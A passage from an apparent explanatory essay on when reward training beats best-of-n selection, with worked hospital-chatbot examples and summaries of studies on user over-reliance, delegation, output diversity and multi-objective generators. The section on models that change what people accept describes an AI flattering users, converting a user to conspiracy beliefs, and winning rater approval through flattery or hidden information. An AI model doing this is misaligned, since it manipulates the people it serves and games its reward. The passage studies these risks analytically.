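| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.333 | 0.166 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

The effect on average value depends on the weights that the hospital uses afterwards:

| Deployment weights | Covariance with training reward | Base generator | Trained generator | Best output |
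|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.033 | 0.580 | 0.749 | A, 0.780 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.608 | B, 0.650 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.024 | 0.620 | 0.467 | C, 0.760 |

With equal weights, B is the best output, and training has made it half as common. Average value still rises slightly because C, the worst output under equal weights, has almost disappeared. The capability tax after training is 0.042, down from a gap of 0.050 before it. If the hospital instead reverses its original weights, training widens the gap from 0.140 to 0.293, so the trained generator is worse than the base.

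The break-even point rises with the strength of training. A very small tilt helps if the deployment weight on being informative is above about 0.45. At λ = 0.1 the weight must exceed 0.49, and in the limit of strong optimisation it must exceed 0.50. A hospital that ends up with a weight of 0.47 would therefore gain from weak training but lose from strong training.

Gans's advice to use a larger λ also applies when the objective may change. A larger λ reduces both the gain and the possible loss. At λ = 1, value under the original weights rises only from 0.580 to 0.612, and value under the reversed weights falls only from 0.620 to 0.596.

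If the weights vary and the generator does not receive them as input, only their average matters, because value is linear in the weights. Suppose the hospital uses (0.8, 0.2) for half its patients and (0.2, 0.8) for the rest. The average weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the generator trained on (0.8, 0.2) has an average value of 0.608. Training on the average weights at λ = 0.1 would give 0.616, and stronger training would approach 0.650. A system that was given each patient's weights and always picked the best output would reach 0.770, not counting the resources needed to find that output. The 0.120 difference between 0.770 and 0.650 is the value of using each patient's weights.

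### Users who stop checking

Users can respond to a better model by checking its outputs less. Let V₀ be the function that turned acceptability into value before training, and V₁ the function after users have adjusted. The total change in welfare is

{E[V₀(QR)] − E[V₀(Q0)]} + {E[V₁(QR)] − E[V₀(QR)]}.

The first bracket is the gain from training if users keep their old habits, and Theorem 4 guarantees that it is not negative. The second is the effect of the new habits on the value of the trained generator's outputs. It can be positive or negative, and the theorem does not bound it.

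Suppose a user gains 1 from an acceptable output and loses 2 from using an unacceptable one. Checking an output reduces its value to the user by 0.2 and catches every unacceptable output, which the user then discards with no further loss. An output with acceptability q is therefore worth q − 0.2 if the user checks it and 3q − 2 if not. In the three-output example, the base generator gives a user who checks everything an average value of 0.543. At λ = 0.2, this average would rise to 0.644 if the user kept checking, but fall to 0.532 if the user stopped because the outputs had improved. The gain of 0.101 from better outputs is slightly smaller than the loss of 0.112 from not checking.

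Both value functions increase with acceptability, so Theorem 4 holds for each. The user can still end up worse off, but only because the value function changed along with the generator. Stronger training can outweigh the loss from no longer checking. At λ = 0.1, a user who has stopped checking gets an average value of 0.657, which is more than before training but less than the 0.686 they would get by continuing to check.

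A user who knows how good the outputs are and chooses the best policy cannot lose in this way, because the old policy is still available and now yields at least as much as before. Users can lose only if they are mistaken or don't bear all the harm that errors cause.

Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some users described checking a system's work at first, then leaving the work to it once it had done well. Some checked less on purpose, because the task was unimportant or they were short of time. Others noticed they were checking less only when something went wrong. One became cautious again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

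Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible defect that failed the checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible defects but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. The experiment did not vary the agent's quality, so it does not measure how much less people would check a better agent's code.

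It does suggest that acceptability leaves out how easily users can notice an error, which is important to them. If training removes mostly visible failures, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and users get fewer reminders to look for them.

People also follow models unevenly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions from a low-confidence subset and found that showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points, and participants adopted the wrong answer more often than not. The benefit thus came mainly from questions the model got right, and there would presumably be more of these with a more accurate model.

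*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much, though this depends on context. For users who start out too sceptical, relying more on a better model would make the second bracket positive.

Records of how people use coding agents cannot alone show whether users are checking too little, because an agent that succeeds more often needs less correction. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session with Claude Code, its coding agent, to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they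 gain experience.

### Users who overrate the model

The mistake can be large enough that a better AI leaves its user worse off. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) shows this in a model where a user must choose a number as close as possible to an unknown target. The target has a mean of zero, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the target. The user can choose zero, pay to learn the target, or delegate to an AI that always misses by b. The user notices only a share r of this bias, so they expect delegation to lose r²b² when it actually loses b².

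For example, let the target have variance 1, so that choosing zero loses 1 on average, and let r be 0.5. Suppose learning the target means a loss of more than 1. With an AI that misses by 2.1, the user expects delegation to lose 1.10, so chooses zero and loses 1 on average. A better AI misses by 1.9. The user now expects delegation to lose 0.90, so delegates, and actually loses 3.61.

The improvement would have helped anyone with a fixed rule for when to delegate, even a bad one. For someone who always delegates, the loss would fall from 4.41 to 3.61. He and colleagues point out that the harm comes only from the change in delegation, and that a user with correct beliefs can't suffer it. As with the split in welfare above, the gain is certain while behaviour stays fixed but can disappear once behaviour responds.

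He et al. also tested whether people overestimate how much an AI agrees with them. In January 2025 they asked 300 people to make choices about risk, waiting, sharing money and strategic games, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. They paid participants for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose what they themselves had chosen. Participants with more experience of such systems did not predict more accurately.

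Newer models may choose more like the average person, which would reduce the first error. The tendency to predict one's own choice may last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI does. But the experiment measured beliefs, and participants did not delegate anything, so the harm in the model remains a theoretical possibility.

### Workers who do not bear the full cost

A better AI can also reduce welfare even when no one misjudges the AI. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs success against effort. The worker's institution gains and loses more from the result, and bears only part of the effort.

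In Huang and colleagues' illustration, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and failure is worth −6 and −12. The institution also subtracts 30 per cent of the worker's effort from its payoff. Suppose the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand, at an effort of 1, and cannot detect the AI's mistakes. Delegating takes no effort.

| | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to institution |
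|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Delegated to the original AI | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated to an improved AI | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The worker does the task by hand when only the original AI is available, but delegates it when the improved AI arrives. This lowers the institution's value from 7.2 to 6.2, even though the AI has become more reliable and the worker has judged it correctly. In this example, the institution loses whenever the AI's success rate is between about 68 and 74 per cent. Below that range the worker does not delegate, and above it both the worker and the institution gain.

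The worker's switch is sudden because value in the model is linear in the probability of delegating, so a tiny improvement can move the worker from never delegating to always delegating. Huang and colleagues find that adding a cost that grows with delegation smooths the switch, but some workers still delegate too much. If workers overestimate the AI, quality falls in a wider range of cases.

Checking can reverse the result. If the worker detected half of the improved AI's errors and redid those tasks by hand, the success rate would rise to 81 per cent. Under the model's assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that access to AI raises the institution's value only if a worker's ability to verify outputs is above a threshold, which depends on how efficiently the worker does the task unaided.

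Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how to estimate the model's quantities, not to test the theory. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 39.5 per cent of cases, compared with 44.7 per cent when working alone. The difference in accuracy is two cases out of 38, so it could easily be due to chance.

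### Users who bring harder prompts

Theorem 4 holds for any fixed mix of prompts, because exact training doesn't make results worse on any prompt. But if the mix shifts toward harder prompts, the average result can get worse even when results improve on every prompt.

The earlier example with easy and hard prompts shows how to separate the two effects. Training raised average acceptability on hard prompts from 0.24 to 0.40 and left it at 0.90 on easy ones. This raised the overall average by 0.08, from 0.57 to 0.65. When the share of hard prompts then rose from half to 80 per cent, the average fell by 0.15, to 0.50. The base generator would have averaged 0.37 on the new mix, so training adds 0.13 there, compared with 0.08 on the old one.

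A lower average does not always mean that users are worse off, because they may be sending more hard prompts. Suppose they used to send 50 easy and 50 hard prompts and now send 50 easy and 200 hard ones. Acceptable answers rise from 57 to 125, and unacceptable ones from 43 to 125. If bad answers do no harm, users are much better off. If a bad answer subtracts as much value as a good one adds, their total value falls from 14 to 0, whereas without the extra prompts it would have risen to 30. Each extra hard prompt is then worth −0.2 on average, so these users would be better off not sending it. They probably send it because they overrate the model.

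A developer should run both generators on the same prompts to find out whether training helped. If the developer compares last year's average with this year's instead, the difference will reflect both the training and the change in the work the generators were given.

The mix of tasks changes in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the shares spent operating software, analysing data and writing documents grew. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27 per cent. The value of most kinds of task also rose, so the increase did not come only from a shift towards more expensive work.

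Success rates rose over the same period, both for people in software-related jobs and for others. Users brought more valuable work, and average quality did not fall. But more valuable tasks are not necessarily harder. Anthropic also had a model judge success from session transcripts, because it could not observe whether people used the results. New versions of the model came out during these months, so the figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of different tasks.

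### Models that change what people accept

Acceptability itself may respond to the model. Suppose users ask whether their business plans are sound, and the base generator gives candid and flattering answers equally often. At first, users would accept a candid answer with probability 0.6 and a flattering one with probability 0.3. After weeks of flattery, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. A generator that always flatters then has the following average acceptability:

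| | Base generator | Flattering generator |
|---|---|---|
| Users' original standard | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Users' later standard | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Flattery makes the answers worse by the original standard but better by the later one. A developer who measures acceptability before and after deployment would see it double from 0.45 to 0.90 and might conclude that training had worked very well, even though the whole increase comes from the change in the users.

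Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions affect the state of the world, and the reward function is fixed. In the dynamic reward version, its actions can also affect a person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The reward for an action can therefore depend on which of these functions is used, and someone has to choose.

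In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially dislikes them, so the first exposure has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure has a reward of 100. If each step is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, but if only his original preferences count, the best policy is never to show him the theories. Neither policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions.

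Using a person's original preferences can also be unsafe. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers learned his reward, the policy that maximises that reward would keep him believing in them and convert him back if he changed his mind. People can also have good reasons to change what they accept. A student may dislike detailed criticism at first and later recognise its value.

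Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to an objective that uses a person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then earn a high reward by persuading the rater, for example through flattery or by hiding information. Training on single answers leaves less room for influence than training on long conversations, but even a system that optimizes only its immediate reward can gain from influencing people. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the user's later trust. A longer horizon would take that loss into account, but would also allow influence that takes many steps to produce a reward.

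Theorem 4 applies to whichever standard the reward matches, as long as that standard stays the same for both generators, so it does not resolve the choice between standards. In the business-plan example, training would have favoured candid answers if the reward had matched the users' original standard.

One objective that Carroll and colleagues propose avoids choosing a single standard by accepting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This objective resembles the previous section's requirement that training leave no ranker worse off, with one person's possible future selves in place of different people, and it is just as demanding. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.

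## Choosing among outputs at deployment instead of in training

The hospital with the drug-dose chatbot could have left its base generator unchanged and used best-of-n, scoring the answers by the weights currently in force. Gans favours this design when objectives may change and the operator has the time and computing power to select among outputs. He describes fine-tuning as doing the same selection in advance, with one search in training replacing a search on every prompt. Fine-tuning is therefore better when users cannot wait, computing power is scarce or the system can draw only a few outputs.

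In Theorem 5, the system picks the best of all possible outputs, but a real system picks from a limited number of sampled outputs, using a scorer that makes mistakes.

### A limited number of draws

The hospital's base generator gives an exact dose (A), a typical range with a warning (B) or a referral (C) equally often. Under the original weights A is worth 0.78, B 0.62 and C 0.34. Among n base draws, the chance of having no A is (2/3)ⁿ and the chance of having only C is (1/3)ⁿ. Missing A costs 0.16, and having only C costs a further 0.28, so the best of n draws is worth on average

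0.78 − 0.16 × (2/3)ⁿ − 0.28 × (1/3)ⁿ.

The same reasoning gives the value of selecting from the generator trained at λ = 0.1 and the values under the reversed weights, (0.2, 0.8). In every case, the system selects outputs using the current weights.

| Draws | Original weights, base | Original weights, trained | Reversed weights, base | Reversed weights, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.749 | 0.620 | 0.467 |
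| 2 | 0.678 | 0.775 | 0.696 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.779 | 0.727 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.741 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.585 |

While the original weights hold, one draw from the trained generator is worth slightly more than the best of four draws from the base generator and slightly less than the best of five, so training saves the hospital three or four draws per question. Once the weights reverse, the trained generator needs eight draws to beat a single base draw and 87 to match the best of three base draws, because only about 1 per cent of its answers are referrals.

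If the hospital shows a single draw, the trained generator has the higher average value as long as the original weights apply to more than 48 per cent of questions. If the hospital can select the best of three draws, that threshold rises to 77 per cent, because selection already provides most of what training would add.

Mild training is a compromise. Compared with the base generator, training at λ = 1 raises the value of the best of three outputs from 0.722 to 0.741 under the original weights but lowers it from 0.727 to 0.711 under the reversed ones.

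### Scorers that make mistakes

The table assumes perfect scores. Suppose instead that the scorer adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.2 to each answer's value, and that A, B and C each cover a very large number of differently worded answers. Independent errors cancel out of the exact tilt, so a generator trained on these scores at λ = 0.1 is still worth 0.749 per draw, although its divergence from the base generator rises by 2. Selection takes the draw with the highest score, so the errors don't average out, and the system now needs about 27 base draws to reach 0.749.

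Reward errors that favour bad outputs harm both selection at deployment and training. In Gans's earlier three-output example, the flawed reward scores an output with acceptability 0.4 slightly above one with acceptability 0.9. When the system selects by this reward, mean acceptability rises from 0.743 to a peak of 0.844 at four draws, then falls below its starting value at 19 draws. When the system is trained on the same reward, mean acceptability peaks at 0.862. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that drawing more outputs makes it easier to find ones that exploit the scorer's errors.

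According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), early theory described the trade-off between reward and divergence but did not guarantee good results when the scorer's reward differs from the true one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate, which is how often a method's outputs win pairwise comparisons. They prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure under minimal conditions on the generator and scorer. Best-of-n can still exploit the scorer's errors, but they also propose a variant that provably does not.

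A good scorer for selection is not always a good reward for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that no scorer does better in best-of-n than one that ranks every output correctly. In training, a less accurate scorer can do better because the speed of learning also depends on how much the rewards vary.

Selection also adapts to a new objective only if the scorer is updated. If the hospital's weights reverse but its scorer still applies the old ones, the output it picks from three base draws is worth 0.500 under the new weights, less than the 0.620 from picking one of the three at random. Reweighting existing scores is easy, but an entirely new criterion, such as a rule about drug interactions, requires new labels and perhaps a new scorer.

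### How many draws training replaces

The most detailed comparison uses images instead of text. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained by a form of GRPO. The training reward was an automatic check that the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it. A separate vision-language model, which answers questions about images, chose among the sampled images.

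| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, chosen by the vision-language model | 58.8% |
| One trained image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect selection | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 trained images, chosen by the vision-language model | 77.8% |

With perfect selection, 7.5 images from the base model did as well as one from the trained model. Even 32 were not enough when the vision-language model made the selection. Most of the shortfall came from the selector, which often passed over a correct image.

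A fair comparison uses the same scorer for both methods. Bhatnagar did this on the 258 prompts whose objects the training reward could recognise. A single image from the base model was correct 27.2 per cent of the time. Using the reward to select the best of 16 images raised this to 43.2 per cent, while training on the reward raised single-image accuracy to 54.6 per cent. Training on this reward therefore improved accuracy more than selecting with it, although 16 is a fairly small number of images to choose from.

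When people judged the images, one image from the trained model beat the best of 16 from the base model by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another, a smaller gap than the automatic judges found. Almost all of the gap came from the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. The trained model led by 37 and 39 points on these prompts, while the two methods were about equal on the other 319. The base model rarely draws the requested layout. When a person looked through eight base images for a position prompt, at least one was correct only 52 per cent of the time, while a single trained image was correct 92 per cent of the time.

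The automatic judges were also less reliable on selected images. A judge of the same kind as the selector passed 34.7 per cent of the wrong images among those selected, compared with 18.8 per cent of the wrong images from the trained model. Selection had favoured mistakes that such models fail to detect. An operator who evaluates best-of-n with a judge similar to its scorer will therefore tend to overrate best-of-n.

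The number of draws that training replaces varies widely between tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares an early training checkpoint of a language model that writes code to produce images with later checkpoints. The later checkpoints' advantage shrinks as the number of draws grows, but extrapolation suggests that it would take between a million and a hundred million draws to disappear. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that a few hundred draws were often enough to eliminate the advantage of training. These figures assume that the system can recognise the best draw.

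### When training repays its cost

In Bhatnagar's measurements, generating 16 images and choosing the best takes 16.4 times as much computing time as generating one. A trained model needs no extra time per image, so the time saved over about 134,000 prompts offsets each 1,000 GPU-hours of training. The trained model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code repository, so offsetting its training would take about 267,000 prompts.

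The choice then depends as much on how long the objective lasts as on how many people use the system. A service with 10,000 prompts a day would recover the 2,000 GPU-hours in 27 days. If its standards changed every two weeks and each change required retraining, best-of-16 would use less computing time. A service with a million prompts a day could retrain weekly and still save computing time, though this doesn't count the cost of collecting new labels.

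Selection may add little delay if a system has enough processors to draw its outputs in parallel, but it still uses many times the computing power of drawing a single output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n.

An operator can also train the model and then choose among its outputs. Under the hospital's original weights, the best of two draws from the trained model is worth 0.775, slightly more than the best of eight draws from the base model. After those weights change, how well this works depends on how varied the trained model's outputs still are.

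### How much variety training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter language models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated the average difference in meaning between the answers. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Changes in variety are percentages of the base model's variety.

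| Models | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, the number of effectively different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The hospital's training at λ = 0.1 similarly reduces three equally common answers to the equivalent of 1.7.

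Most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's outputs came before reinforcement learning, when the models learned to imitate examples. The Think models' examples came from only two other models, which probably explains why the Think models lost so much variety at that stage. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so these figures do not measure how much variety the exact tilt would remove.

An operator may gain less by keeping the base generator if π0 has already learned from human demonstrations, as InstructGPT's had, because that training may have removed much of its variety. An operator who wants a wide choice of outputs may need to go back to an earlier model, whose typical output is worse.

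Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which no operator would miss. Karouzos and colleagues excluded these by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following exact instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained. The figure was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent on another.

Choosing among a model's outputs helps less when the outputs are less varied. On school mathematics problems, majority voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's accuracy by 24 per cent and the final Think model's by only 0.4 per cent, but the Think model already answered 93 per cent correctly and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model gained 15 per cent from voting, while a Think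 model with its reasoning switched off, which had half as much variety among its correct answers, gained 7 per cent.

Variety alone does not guarantee good outputs. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models had 63 per cent less variety than the base model, but a language-model judge preferred their stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons.

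### Generators that accept different weights

A developer can also train for several objectives and let the operator choose between them at deployment. The simplest method fixes a compromise during training, so nobody can adjust it later. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and harmlessness in separate rounds, with a constraint to preserve the earlier round's gains. GPT-4 compared the 7-billion-parameter version with a model trained only on helpfulness. The compromise model won 48 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 63 per cent on harmlessness, so it gave up little helpfulness for a good deal more harmlessness.

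A *preference-conditioned* generator takes the weights as part of its input. If the hospital's generator produced the exact tilt at λ = 0.1 for whatever weights it received, a single draw would be worth 0.749 under the original weights and 0.728 under the reversed ones, the latter being about the same as the best of three base draws. Training on the average weights gave at most 0.650 on an even mix of the two weightings.

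Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, built such a generator from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first created ten functions that each combine scores on several criteria in a different way and rise with every score. They labelled each training response with the function on which it ranked highest relative to other responses, added that label to the prompt and trained the model on the result. At deployment, a program converts the user's weights into one of the ten labels. They used labels because language models often misread numbers, so writing target scores directly into the prompt is unreliable.

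They compared their method with *Rewards-in-Context*, which writes the scores into the prompt, and with *Rewarded Soups*, which trains one model per criterion and averages the models' parameters according to the user's weights. On a dialogue task with two criteria, their method took 11.3 GPU-hours to train, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 69.5 for Rewarded Soups. It also achieved better trade-offs between the criteria, according to reward models. No humans judged the outputs, so we don't know how much of the improvement users would notice. Ten labels also give only coarse control, and there is no label for a criterion left out of training.

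Combining models while they generate text avoids retraining for new weights. Suppose a developer trains one generator on each criterion, with the same base and the same λ. Raising each generator's probability for an output to the power of that criterion's weight, multiplying the results and rescaling gives

π1(z)^w₁ × … × π_K(z)^w_K ∝ π0(z) exp((w₁q¹(z) + … + w_K q^K(z))/λ).

The right side is the exact tilt for the combined reward, because the weights add up to one. In the hospital example, this combination with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.749, the same value as the trained generator. Using the informative generator for 80 per cent of questions and the cautious one for the rest gives 0.692, because the cautious generator usually refers patients to a pharmacist.

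The formula is exact for whole outputs, but language models produce one token at a time, and multiplying and rescaling at each token gives a somewhat different distribution. Working token by token also requires running every model for every token. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters so that only one model has to run, but the averaged model isn't guaranteed to match the formula either.

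### Training for the selection that will follow

When a system will select among several draws, the best generator to train is usually different from the best one for a single draw. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the ideal generator for a given selection method still solves the ordinary penalised problem, but with a different reward, which measures how much the final result would improve if an output became slightly more likely.

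For best-of-n, they measure the result by how often the selected output beats the best of n base draws. Let u be an output's rank among base outputs, from 0 to 1, and let F(u) be the chance that one draw from the trained generator ranks no higher than u. The slope of the ideal reward at u is then proportional to

(u × F(u))ⁿ⁻¹.

With one draw, the slope is the same at every rank. With four draws, it is 64 times as steep at the top as in the middle while the generator is still close to the base. Replacing a poor draw with a mediocre one rarely changes which draw wins, so training should concentrate on making excellent outputs more common.

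The developer does not need to know n exactly. In tests on dialogues, Balashankar and colleagues found that rewards designed for two or four draws beat the competing methods even when the system drew 32. Their reward for resisting repeated attacks, which is steepest at the lowest scores, raised win rates on the worst of several draws by up to 5 per cent.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) pursues a similar goal by training for the highest reward among k draws. It also reviews methods that train a generator to imitate best-of-n with a single draw. These methods save computation but build the scorer's current objective into the generator, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

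A developer who expects the objective to vary can train for that too. Suppose half the hospital's patients have weights (0.8, 0.2) and half have (0.2, 0.8), and the system draws three answers and selects one using the patient's weights. Without a KL penalty, the best generator that ignores the weights and is trained for a single draw always gives B, so drawing three answers still yields only 0.650. The best generator for three draws produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35, and reaches 0.728. The untrained base generator, which produces each answer equally often, reaches 0.724.
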